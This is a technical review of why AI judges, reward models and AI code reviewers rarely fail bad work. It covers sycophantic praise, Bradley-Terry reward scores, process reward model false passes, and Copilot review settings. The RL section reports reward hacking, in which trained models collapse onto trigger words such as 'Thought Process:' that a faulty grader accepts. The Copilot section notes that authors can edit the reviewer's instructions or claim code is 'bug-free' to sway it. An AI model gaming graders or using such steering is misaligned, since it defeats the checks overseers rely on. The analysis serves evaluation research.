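In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how much four recent models overpraise users. They estimated how much praise each contribution deserved, based on its quality and the ability expected of that user, and counted anything beyond that as excessive. They fitted the estimate to their own labels for replies from two of the models. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with those labels, so the exact rates of excessive praise depend on whose standard is used.

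Excessive praise was common where quality was a matter of judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% of replies to economics answers and 0.3% to chemistry answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate on moral reasoning was 67.7%. Claude even found something "genuinely interesting" in the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance."

When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" to the same contributions, the rate of excessive praise rose in all four models, from 10.0% to 13.9% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.4% to 37.7% in Qwen3 30B. A judge's prompt is also a request for an opinion, though usually a more formal one.

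GPT-5.4's praise also varied too little with merit. It gave about ten times the warranted praise in the 10% of conversations that deserved the least, and less than a quarter of the warranted amount in the 10% that deserved the most. This resembles scale compression, but the second figure is less reliable because the estimate was designed to detect too much praise rather than too little.

A user's apparent ability had a modest effect on praise. On questions with a right answer, Claude gave praise in 67.7% of replies to users with the lowest expected ability and about 51% of replies to those with the highest. GPT-5.4 showed no clear trend, and on the more subjective tasks expected ability made little difference for any model. Extra encouragement for a beginner can be appropriate, so this difference is not necessarily sycophancy.

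Models also respond to signs that the work is their own. Anthropic's engineer found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, especially in design. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, labelling work as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false. This is evidence that the judge favours itself, which it could do without any tendency to please a human author.

Vennemeyer and colleagues measured replies to users, not grades. Other results count against politeness as a general cause of lenient verdicts. Sunkavalli's judges, all tuned for conversation, gave English essays lower scores than the human raters did. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it usually failed the code and then described it as correct. If politeness tuning makes judges lenient, it must do so only for some tasks or prompts.

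### Explanations that do not involve politeness

A judge may have no rule for turning flaws into scores. If a prompt asks for a list of problems and a grade from 1 to 10, the judge has to decide how many points to deduct for each problem. People are inconsistent at this too. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) describes a human assessor who wrote "Decent number of citations" about three essays and scored them 6, 7 and 8. But a missing rule cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues gave their auditor written descriptions of the scores, and Mao and colleagues gave their judges a marking scheme that assigned points to each step.

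The scale, the order of the output and the number of criteria could also weaken the link between assessment and score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied all three in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Two fairly small judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether two models' answers to medical and scientific questions met written criteria, which made eight combinations of judge, answering model and subject. A larger model checked whether each explanation supported its verdict.

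| Change to the judge's task | How often the explanation supported the verdict | Effect on leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Less often in 7 of 8 combinations | Depended on the judge |
| Verdict before the explanation instead of after | More often in 7 of 8 combinations | More lenient |
| All criteria in one prompt instead of one at a time | Much less often for the smaller judge, mixed for the larger | Smaller judge more lenient |

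The first result supports the idea that a vague scale causes mismatches. The prompt defined 0 as no match and 10 as full satisfaction, but described the scores in between only as partial satisfaction. However, the checking model had different instructions for the two formats, which may explain some of the difference.

Giving the verdict before the explanation raised the TPR and lowered the TNR, so an early verdict can make a judge more lenient. But it also made contradictions less common, probably because the judge then wrote an explanation to justify its verdict. An early verdict could therefore keep a flaw out of the written assessment, which would lower d instead of raising e. It cannot explain the generous scores from Mao and colleagues' judges, because their prompt asked for the reasoning before the score.

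Zhang and colleagues treated the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct, so the changes in TPR and TNR reflect agreement with other AI judges, not with people. The effect of grading many criteria at once may also be limited to weak judges. Anthropic's evaluator had 27 criteria to check in one stage of a project, but it ran on a far more capable model than Qwen2.5-3B.

Judges may also have learned the mismatch from people. In the freelance marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied, star ratings rose faster than the written comments grew more positive. A model that learned from such reviews could combine harsh words with a passable score even if it was never tuned to be polite.

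### An experiment that would separate the causes

A good test would use flaws that judges reliably report, such as Liu and colleagues' planted dead ends. Detection would then stay constant, and any change in the verdicts would come from how often the judge excused a flaw. The experimenters would train several versions of one model that differed only in how much reward they received for pleasant feedback. Each version would grade the same work under different instructions. The proposed causes lead to different predictions:

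| Proposed cause | What should make the judge excuse fewer flaws |
|---|---|
| Politeness tuning | Less reward for pleasant feedback during training |
| No rule linking flaws to scores | An instruction to fail any work with a critical flaw |
| Vague scale | A definition for every score, or a plain pass or fail |
| Verdict given too early | Writing the assessment before the verdict |
| Habits learned from human reviews | Training on more candid reviews |

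Several causes could act together, so the experimenters would need to test the changes in combination as well as separately. If politeness tuning still had an effect when the judge had a clear rule, a defined scale and time to reason first, the other explanations in the table could not easily account for that effect.

A simpler version would keep the model fixed and change only whether the prompt mentions that the author will read the grade. The prompt would need careful wording because, as *BASIL* (2025) points out, a prompt designed to provoke sycophancy can also contain valid evidence, so a changed answer may be reasonable. For example, telling the judge that a program is someone's first attempt could justify a gentler standard.

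Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Zhang and colleagues varied the scale and the order, but not the tuning. Liu and colleagues defined the scores, but did not compare the results with those from an undefined scale. Ho and colleagues found that a base model and its tuned version gave failing verdicts to almost the same share of unsound research proposals, which suggests that politeness tuning contributes little to that model's leniency. But they compared only the verdicts, so the two versions could still have differed in how many flaws they noticed and how many they excused.

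## Why reward models have no natural failing score

An LLM judge can write "invalid", though it seldom does. Most reward models have no equivalent because they learn from comparisons, which show which of two answers a person preferred but not whether either was acceptable. Perfectly candid raters wouldn't fix this, so it is a separate problem from the skewed human ratings discussed earlier.

### Scores that only rank answers

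To train such a reward model, a developer shows people a prompt with two responses and asks which is better. The developer then usually fits the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into scores. If the responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_better − r_worse).

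Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the formula assumes each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value, then picks the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's two biases is assumed to follow a logistic distribution, which produces the formula above.

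Only the difference between two responses' scores matters. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first response. It predicts the same for scores of −5 and −6, or 102 and 101. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. A score of 1.5 could belong to an excellent answer to one question and a useless answer to another, so no fixed score marks an answer as unacceptable.

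In practice, one network scores the responses to all the prompts, which may keep the constants fairly similar, but the loss does not require this. Sun, Shen and Ton see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would put all the scores on one scale, with a single unknown constant, but these comparisons still would not show where to put the pass mark, because even the best response in the data might be bad.

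Developers can often ignore the missing zero point. Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to help improve a language model's outputs. The missing zero point becomes a problem when someone wants a verdict, as in safety gating, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says requires an extra calibration step to turn scores into probabilities. That step needs labels of acceptability, which the comparisons do not contain.

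Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, has the same problem, because the winning score doesn't reliably show when all the answers are bad.

Annotators have sometimes been able to reject both answers. One public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, includes the label "Neither response is valid" (Rho and Lee, 2025, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*). Its developers cleaned the data by removing the examples with this label, so the reward model was never trained on the annotators' failing verdicts.

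### Letting people reject every answer

Rho and Lee propose keeping the rejections as training data. A labeller sees one or more responses and either chooses one or rejects them all. They call the rejection an *outside option*, a term from economic models of choice, and fix its score at zero. With J responses, the probability that the labeller chooses response i is

P(i) = e^R_i / (1 + e^R_1 + … + e^R_J).

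The 1 in the denominator is e⁰, which represents the outside option. Adding a constant to all the scores now changes the predictions, as this example with two responses shows:

| Scores of the two responses | Labeller chooses the first | Labeller chooses the second | Labeller rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

In both rows, 73% of the labellers who choose a response choose the first, so ordinary comparisons could not distinguish the two cases, but the rejections can. A response's score is now the logarithm of the odds that a labeller would choose it over rejecting everything. A score of zero means the labeller is equally likely to do either, and a negative score is a failing verdict.

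The zero depends on what the labellers will tolerate, so lenient labellers will set it at a lower standard. Rho and Lee expect this tolerance to vary with the prompt. People may accept small faults in a story that they would not accept in a factual answer.

Discarding data can also shift the zero. Rho and Lee warn against removing some of the cases where labellers rejected everything, even if such cases are very common and a developer wants to balance the data. By their formula, removing half of them would raise every score by ln 2, or about 0.69, so a response that should score −0.5 would pass.

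Their experiment used film reviews and simulated labellers. They trained Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, to write positive reviews and had it continue the openings of negative ones. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1. To simulate a labeller's choice, a program added random noise to the scores of two continuations and to the outside option's score of zero, then recorded the option with the highest result. The reward model learned from 10,000 of these choices.

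The zero alone did not make best-of-N selection safe. With one candidate per prompt, the reward model passed 104 continuations that the classifier labelled negative. With 32 candidates, it passed 210, although the average quality of the selected continuations rose. Selecting the highest score favours candidates the reward model has overrated, and a larger pool contains more of them. Rho and Lee's argument that false passes increase with N applies to hard prompts, for which the language model rarely produces anything acceptable. If the model can produce good answers at all, though, a large enough pool will contain some.

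Their solution is to raise the pass mark as the number of candidates grows. The pass mark τ for N candidates satisfies

F(τ)^N = F(0),

where F(r) is the share of scores on hard prompts that are no higher than r. The best of N candidates is then no more likely to pass than a single candidate was with a pass mark of zero. The system generates 16 candidates and returns the best one if its score exceeds 0.60. Otherwise it generates another 16 and applies a pass mark of 0.75 to the best of all 32. If that fails as well, the system can decline to answer. The table shows the results for 2,000 decisions.

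| Procedure | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, pass mark of zero | 210 | 74 | 95% | 46% |
| Up to two batches of 16, rising pass mark | 63 | 548 | 66% | 84% |

The rising pass mark prevented 147 false passes and added 474 false fails, or about three for each false pass prevented. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, d′ fell from about 1.6 to 1.4 and the criterion rose from −0.9 to 0.3. The change therefore made the system stricter but no better at telling good answers from bad.

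The simulated labellers also behaved exactly as the reward model's formula assumes, but real people may not. The method has not yet been shown to work with human rejections. Developers who want to try it need new labels, because ordinary comparison data has no outside option.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds a label of good, normal or bad to each response in a comparison. Its reward model rates responses from 1 to 9, and training pushes bad responses towards 1 to 3 and good ones towards 7 to 9. In a test on 100 good and 100 bad answers selected by experts, the ratings moved into the intended ranges. These were clear cases, so the test provides little evidence about borderline work.

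A version trained without the quality labels already rated most of the good answers above 5 and most of the bad ones below 5. This may be because it gives its ratings as ordinary numerals, and the underlying language model had learned from other text what high and low ratings mean. If so, a reward model can learn a rough pass mark from something other than its comparisons.

### Process reward models pass most bad steps

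Process reward models usually learn from solution steps labelled right or wrong, so their training data does contain failing verdicts. Many of these models still pass most bad steps.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) measured this in *PRMBENCH* with a benchmark for process reward models that has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. They took correct solutions from PRM800K, a public collection of mathematics solutions with step-by-step labels, and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to contain errors. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved more than 92% of the changes.

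*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) later reported results for more models on the same benchmark. The table combines both sets. GPT-4o is an ordinary language model prompted to judge the steps, and the other models are process reward models.

| Model | Good steps passed (TPR) | Bad steps failed (TNR) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 54.0% |
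| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| ReasonEval-34B | 79.1% | 48.4% | 63.8% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% | 54.9% |

The three most lenient models have rates similar to those of Jain and colleagues' judges of student feedback. GenPRM-7B fails almost half of the good steps in Agrawal and colleagues' results, which makes it an exception to their claim that existing models consistently pass too many steps. Its balanced accuracy is nearly the same as Qwen-PRM-7B's, so the two models differ mainly in which errors they make. Skywork-7B is even more severe, but its rates are less certain because Song and colleagues report two very different overall scores for it.

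Part of the low TNR comes from the benchmark's definition of a bad step. In about a quarter of the problems, the planted faults are redundant or circular steps, and a redundant step can be true. It is somewhat reasonable for a model trained to check mathematical correctness to pass such a step. Qwen-PRM-7B averaged 52 on these problems and 71 on problems with false or inconsistent statements, so it probably detects real mistakes better than its overall TNR suggests.

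### Why the labels are unbalanced

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A single wrong step makes a solution wrong, even if every step before it is right. If each step independently had a 73.1% chance of being correct, about 15% of six-step solutions would be correct.

The usual training method treats each step as a separate yes/no question. The odds that a step is correct are 2.7 to 1 in this data, so a model trained this way, like the judges trained on skewed scores, should fail a step only when the evidence of a fault outweighs those odds.

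This imbalance is enough to produce most of Qwen-PRM-7B's lean toward passing steps. The model's rates imply a d′ of about 1.18 and a criterion of about −1.09. With the same d′ and a 2.7-to-1 mix of good and bad steps, the most accurate criterion would be about −0.85. However, that ratio comes from Agrawal and colleagues' count of the labels in PRM800K, and they did not report the mix in Qwen-PRM-7B's own training data.

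Another of their results suggests that imbalance is not the whole problem. When they trained Qwen-PRM-7B further on equal numbers of good and bad steps, using the ordinary loss, the rate of false passes fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. Training on the same steps in pairs lowered it to 61.8%. The additional training may have been too short to undo what the model had already learned, so imbalance could still be the original cause.

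### Training on pairs of steps

In the paired version, each training example contains a good and a bad next step for the same partial solution. The loss is −log σ(r_good − r_bad), so the model learns to score the good step higher than the bad one instead of learning each label separately.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raised the total to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solution and labelling them as bad next steps. In the solution of a quadratic equation, for example, the final root may be correct but comes too early if the solver has not yet simplified the equation. These *hard negatives* resemble good steps, so the model cannot reject them just for being off topic. During training, the researchers dropped pairs that the model ranked the wrong way round and presented the rest from easy to hard.

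The full method, called PRISM, reduced Qwen-PRM-7B's false passes from 69.3% to 47.1% but increased its false fails from 4.3% to 12.7%. On this benchmark, where about one step in seven is bad, the model failed roughly two more good steps for each additional bad step it caught. With ReasonEval-7B, false passes similarly fell from 78.8% to 61.7%, and false fails rose from 4.2% to 13.6%. Some of the new false fails may come from the hard negatives, which teach a model to reject true statements when they appear early.

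Much of the change in Qwen-PRM-7B looks like the effect of a higher pass mark. Its d′ rose only from about 1.18 to 1.21, while its criterion moved from −1.09 to −0.53. A developer could get a similar shift by raising the pass mark, without new training. But Agrawal and colleagues compared the two models at many pass marks and report that PRISM has a better trade-off between false passes and false fails. The d′ values can't confirm or rule this out, because each comes from a single pair of rates.

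The paired loss has the same form as Bradley-Terry, so it does not set a pass mark either. Agrawal and colleagues regard the scores' absolute level as a nuisance because only the gap between good and bad steps affects which step a search selects. That is reasonable for search, but anyone who wants pass/fail verdicts from the retrained model still has to determine where its pass mark should be.

### How false passes limit best-of-N selection

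Agrawal and colleagues also derived a limit on what best-of-N selection can achieve with a grader that makes false passes. Suppose the grader only passes or fails each candidate, and the system returns one of those that passed. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct and a the rate of false passes. If the grader passes every correct candidate, then out of all candidates a share p are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)a are wrong and pass. With many candidates, at least one will almost certainly pass, so the chance of returning a correct one approaches

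p / (p + (1 − p)a).

With p = 0.3, the limit is about 38% at Qwen-PRM-7B's false-pass rate of 69.3% and about 48% at PRISM's rate of 47.1%. Generating more candidates cannot raise the limit, because wrong candidates keep passing at the same rate. With no false passes, the limit would be 100%.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false fails only slow the search, but this is true only if there are no false passes. With both kinds of error, the limit is

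p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p)a).

Including the false fails lowers the limits to about 37% before the retraining and 44% after it, so the increase is 7 percentage points instead of 9. By the same formula, GenPRM-7B has a limit of 46%, although its balanced accuracy is no better than Qwen-PRM-7B's. A severe grader can therefore work well for this kind of selection, because the system needs to keep only one good candidate.

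These figures assume many independent candidates and a grader whose error rates are the same for all of them. They also treat the error rates as applying to whole answers, although the benchmark measured single steps. If an answer passes only when all its steps pass, and the grader's errors on different steps are independent, the step rates give the right limit for wrong answers with exactly one bad step. Wrong answers with more bad steps would be easier to screen out.

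Real reward models also give graded scores instead of a plain pass or fail. The result of using them depends on which answers score highest, and a false-pass rate measured at one pass mark may be a poor guide to which answers those are. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models each select the best of eight answers to problems from two mathematics benchmarks. The models' average accuracies ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1% and had almost no correlation with their scores on PRMBench. Skywork-7B, which grades severely, did best, but by less than a percentage point.

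Seven models with such similar results are too few to show that step-level errors don't matter. Agrawal and colleagues did find better selection on both mathematics and programming problems after retraining. But they added up the scores of all the candidates that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total, so a change in the general level of the scores could have contributed to the improvement.

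### What false passes do during training

In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, and training raises the probability of those with an above-average reward. If a grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a good answer receives TPR on average and a bad one receives 1 − TNR. Subtracting the group's average reward cancels anything that raises all the rewards equally, so leniency alone does not stop the model from learning. The constant in a Bradley-Terry score does not matter for the same reason.

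Only the difference between the two average rewards, TPR + TNR − 1, remains. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this difference J and derives how it should affect training. If J is positive, the model learns, and the grader's errors mainly slow it down. If J is zero, as for a grader that passes everything, the model drifts without improving. If J is negative, the model ends up giving mostly wrong answers. Qwen-PRM-7B has a J of about 0.26 on single steps, so by this analysis a model could still learn something from it.

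The type of error also matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grader errors in this kind of training. In the experiments that accompany the analysis of J, a model trained on programming tasks scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes.

Models can tolerate many grading errors if the errors are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, using automatic tests as the grader. They reversed the test results for all the answers in randomly chosen groups. Reversing up to 20% of the groups reduced the final score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% reduced it by about two. The true losses could be somewhat larger, since the uncertainty range at 20% included losses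 of up to 2.9 points.

A real grader's errors are less random, because it tends to misjudge the same kinds of answer repeatedly. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model as judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. The smaller judge still passed more than 90% of the good answers, so its high TPR did not prevent the decline. They trained only once with each judge, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the damage came from false passes.

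Even persistent false passes do not always do much harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems using either faulty tests, which passed some wrong programs, or repaired ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The amount of wrongly rewarded code also stayed flat, so the models did not learn to exploit the faulty tests.

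The outcome is much worse when a model can easily produce the trigger for a false pass. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the grader instead wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time. In another experiment, an LLM judge was prone to passing phrases that sound like the start of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

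Process reward models can cause similar damage. Agrawal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with Qwen-PRM-7B as the reward and again with the PRISM version. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, the model solved 31.2% with the original reward model and 42.5% with PRISM. On the other five tests, the model trained with PRISM scored higher on two and slightly lower on two, and both versions scored zero on the fifth. Gupta and Joshi list what appears to be the same run with the original reward model, in which GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. If so, PRISM reduced the damage but still left the model far below 71.1%.

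A false-pass rate measured before training may also no longer hold by the end of it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the true negative rate of a grader without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. That study did not involve reinforcement learning, and nobody has directly measured how much of this decline occurs during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the outputs of the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

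## Why AI code reviews rarely block a change

A reward model cannot fail an answer until someone chooses a pass mark. Similarly, GitHub by default lets its AI code reviewer, Copilot, comment on code but not give a verdict. A lack of failing verdicts from such a tool is therefore weak evidence of how generously the underlying model judges code.

### How a review stops a merge

Developers on GitHub propose a change by opening a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or remove. Reviewers attach comments to particular lines, then submit the review with one of three formal outcomes.

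| Outcome | Meaning | Usual effect where a merge needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Feedback without a verdict | None |
| Approve | The change can go in | Counts towards the required approvals |
| Request changes | The change should not go in yet | Blocks the merge until the reviewer approves a later version or someone dismisses the review |

The last two effects occur only if the reviewer has enough access to the repository. If a repository doesn't require approval, a request for changes is only a warning, and anyone with permission to merge can ignore it. Some repositories also block a merge until every comment thread is marked as resolved, so even a plain comment can hold up a change, but only until someone clicks to resolve it.

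To block a bad change, an AI reviewer has to find the flaw, judge it serious enough to block the change, and submit a request for changes. LLM judges often fail at the first two steps, and a product's design can make the third impossible. If a tool can only comment, and every review that doesn't block counts as a pass, its true negative rate (TNR), the share of bad changes it blocks, is 0% even if it finds every bug and rates each one critical.

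### Copilot can approve but not request changes

According to GitHub's documentation as of September 2026, Copilot labels each of its review comments "High", "Medium" or "Low" in severity. By default, it submits the review as a comment regardless of the labels. A "High" label helps the developer decide what to fix first but doesn't stop the merge.

Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot approve pull requests. The option, described in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, is off by default and in public preview. Copilot's approval counts like a teammate's, and GitHub withdraws it if the author adds commits. Every Copilot review now also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment alone doesn't affect merging. The documentation describes no setting that lets Copilot request changes.

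Administrators who turn on approvals therefore let Copilot pass a change but not formally fail it. If a repository requires one approval and Copilot withholds its own, a person has to approve the change instead. One teammate's approval is then enough, whereas a request for changes would normally still block the change after that approval.

Letting Copilot approve changes also makes its false passes more harmful. In a repository that requires only one approval, a bad change could merge without any person approving it. Administrators can reduce this risk by choosing which files Copilot may approve.

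Copilot also reads its custom instructions from the branch under review, so an author can change them in the same pull request as the code. GitHub presents this as a way to test new instructions before merging them. This feature might also make approvals easier to get, since claiming that code was "bug-free" greatly reduced reports of vulnerabilities in Mitropoulos and colleagues' experiment.

Copilot's rules don't apply to every AI reviewer. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) describes CodeRabbit, Sourcery and PR-Agent as tools that post review decisions as well as line comments. There is very little data on how often those tools give a failing decision.

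### The only published count of verdicts

No large study appears to have published how often AI reviewers approve changes or request more work. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) come closest with a small count in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*. They took 3,109 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests written by AI coding agents, and sorted them by the most definitive outcome any reviewer had given. AI tools were the only reviewers on 281 pull requests, and all 281 received only neutral comments, with no approvals or requests for changes.

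Zero out of 281 would normally suggest a true rate below about 1%. But these reviews came from a limited number of tools, and each tool's settings probably determined the outcome. Some of the tools were security scanners rather than general reviewers. For example, GitHub's scanner reviewed 36 of the 98 pull requests in this group that developers closed without merging.

Chowdhury and colleagues included only pull requests with at least one comment on the code, so their count would also leave out an AI reviewer that approved a change without commenting. When people and AI tools reviewed the same pull request, the count does not show who requested changes.

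Chowdhury and colleagues found that AI reviewers did not approve or request changes on their own in 2025. They conclude that the tools cannot do so, but their data don't show this, and Copilot can now approve changes. Because the tools in this sample never formally approved anything, the data also don't support the common complaint that AI reviewers approve almost everything. That complaint rests on indirect evidence, such as how often changes merge after an AI review.

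Of the 281 pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, developers merged 45%, closed 35% without merging and left 20% open. Where only people had reviewed, and had also left only neutral comments, developers merged 68% and closed 22%. Developers therefore closed many pull requests that had received no failing verdict. Projects may leave their less promising pull requests to AI tools, so the lower merge rate doesn't show that the AI comments caused the rejections.

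### Whether a person also reviews the change

A tool that only comments can still help stop bad code if a person reads the comments and acts on them. The lack of a verdict matters more when people rarely do this.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for AI reviews of 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents. They found at least one review on 248,641 of them (8.8%), and in most cases the same product had written and reviewed the code. The true number is probably higher, because they could count only reviews with a recognisable signature. They did not record whether people had also reviewed the code or report formal outcomes.

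Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev, to study human involvement in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. They examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, and 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a review, 59% were reviewed only by AI tools, 10% only by people, and 31% by both.

AI tools can also be the only reviewers of code written by people. Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same repositories. Among those that received reviews, AI tools were the only reviewers for 58% of the agent-written pull requests and 53% of the human-written ones.

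*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of the same set of agent-written pull requests, and none on 98.2% of those by OpenAI's Codex. Duma and colleagues' figure was lower, at 61%, probably because they counted more kinds of review activity. Chowdhury and colleagues' sample is about the same size as the group of pull requests that received comments, so their count of verdicts probably doesn't cover the ones that received none.

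A maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything, and Duma and colleagues had to count such changes as unreviewed.

These AIDev figures also describe an early period, because the data end in August 2025. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed a different set of projects for longer. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for human-written ones.

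That trend is encouraging, but it depends on who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable share for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets either more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as the author.

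A human review can also be brief. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. When an AI agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person then added one short comment. In one example, the person could not reproduce the bug but wrote that "the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The paper also identified pull requests with more than three rounds of requested changes, but it counted requests from people and AI tools together.

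### Many comments, few reasons to block

AI reviewers are almost always polite, but this doesn't show that they are reluctant to criticise, because a reviewer can demand a fix politely. Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, had GPT-5.1 classify 7,416 comments by 29 review bots and found that 99.8% were civil. The few uncivil ones called redundant code "useless". In about a third of the comments, the bot told the developer what to do.

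Developers more often complain that these tools criticise too much than too little. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines developers' replies to CodeRabbit, the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace in March 2026. In 31,073 exchanges across 239 projects, developers rejected 56.3% of CodeRabbit's comments, accepted 36.4% and discussed the other 7.3%.

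Developers rejected comments about how the code worked as often as comments about how easy it would be to maintain, so the rejections were not mainly about trivial matters. They rejected 35.8% of the comments on how the code worked as invalid, for example because the bug did not exist or someone had already fixed it. They rejected maintainability comments mainly because the advice did not fit the project's way of working.

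These rates cover only comments that received a reply, about 9% of the 332,693 that Lin and colleagues collected. Developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, while those who disagree have a reason to explain why. Rejections may therefore be less common among all comments, though developers could also have ignored many of the unanswered ones. Acceptance has risen since CodeRabbit's release.

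*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured missed bugs and unhelpful comments together. The researchers started from bugs that developers fixed in large open-source Python projects and traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it. Their manually checked set has 174 such pull requests. The original reviewers let all of these bugs through, so the bugs are probably harder to spot than average.

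Two OpenAI models reviewed each pull request, either in one pass or in repeated passes that prompted them to look for bugs they had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted their comments into those that found the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise (wrong, irrelevant or insignificant comments). The table's figures for comments per pull request are calculated from the published rates.

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments per pull request | Noise per pull request |
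|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27% | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2, repeated passes | 33% | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, one pass | 18% | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, repeated passes | 28% | 8.6 | 4.5 |

The best reviewer missed two thirds of the known bugs, although it left more than six comments per pull request. Most of GPT-5.2's comments were valid suggestions about issues other than the known bugs. Repeated passes found more bugs but added noise, especially with the smaller model.

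None of these reviewers gave a verdict, so someone would have to choose which comments justify blocking a change. Blocking after any comment would block nearly every change. Blocking only when the reviewer found the known bug would give a TNR of 18% to 33%. CR-Bench cannot show how many good changes a rule between these two would block, because every pull request in it contains a bug.

In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue reports running an AI reviewer called Vet on code that an AI agent had written for 15 programming tasks. The code had passed every test, but Vet raised issues with 8 of the 15. In six cases it asked for more tests, and in the other two it reported a possible logic error or a risk of failure when the program runs.

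If every issue Vet raised had blocked the change, it would have failed 8 of the 15 working solutions, for a TPR of 47%. If only the possible errors had blocked it, Vet would have failed two, for a TPR of 87%. Some of these failing verdicts might have been justified, since code that passes its tests can still have faults. Both rates are rough because there were only 15 tasks, but they show how a reviewer can comment on half of all changes and have good reason to block very few.

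### Why a vendor might leave out the failing verdict

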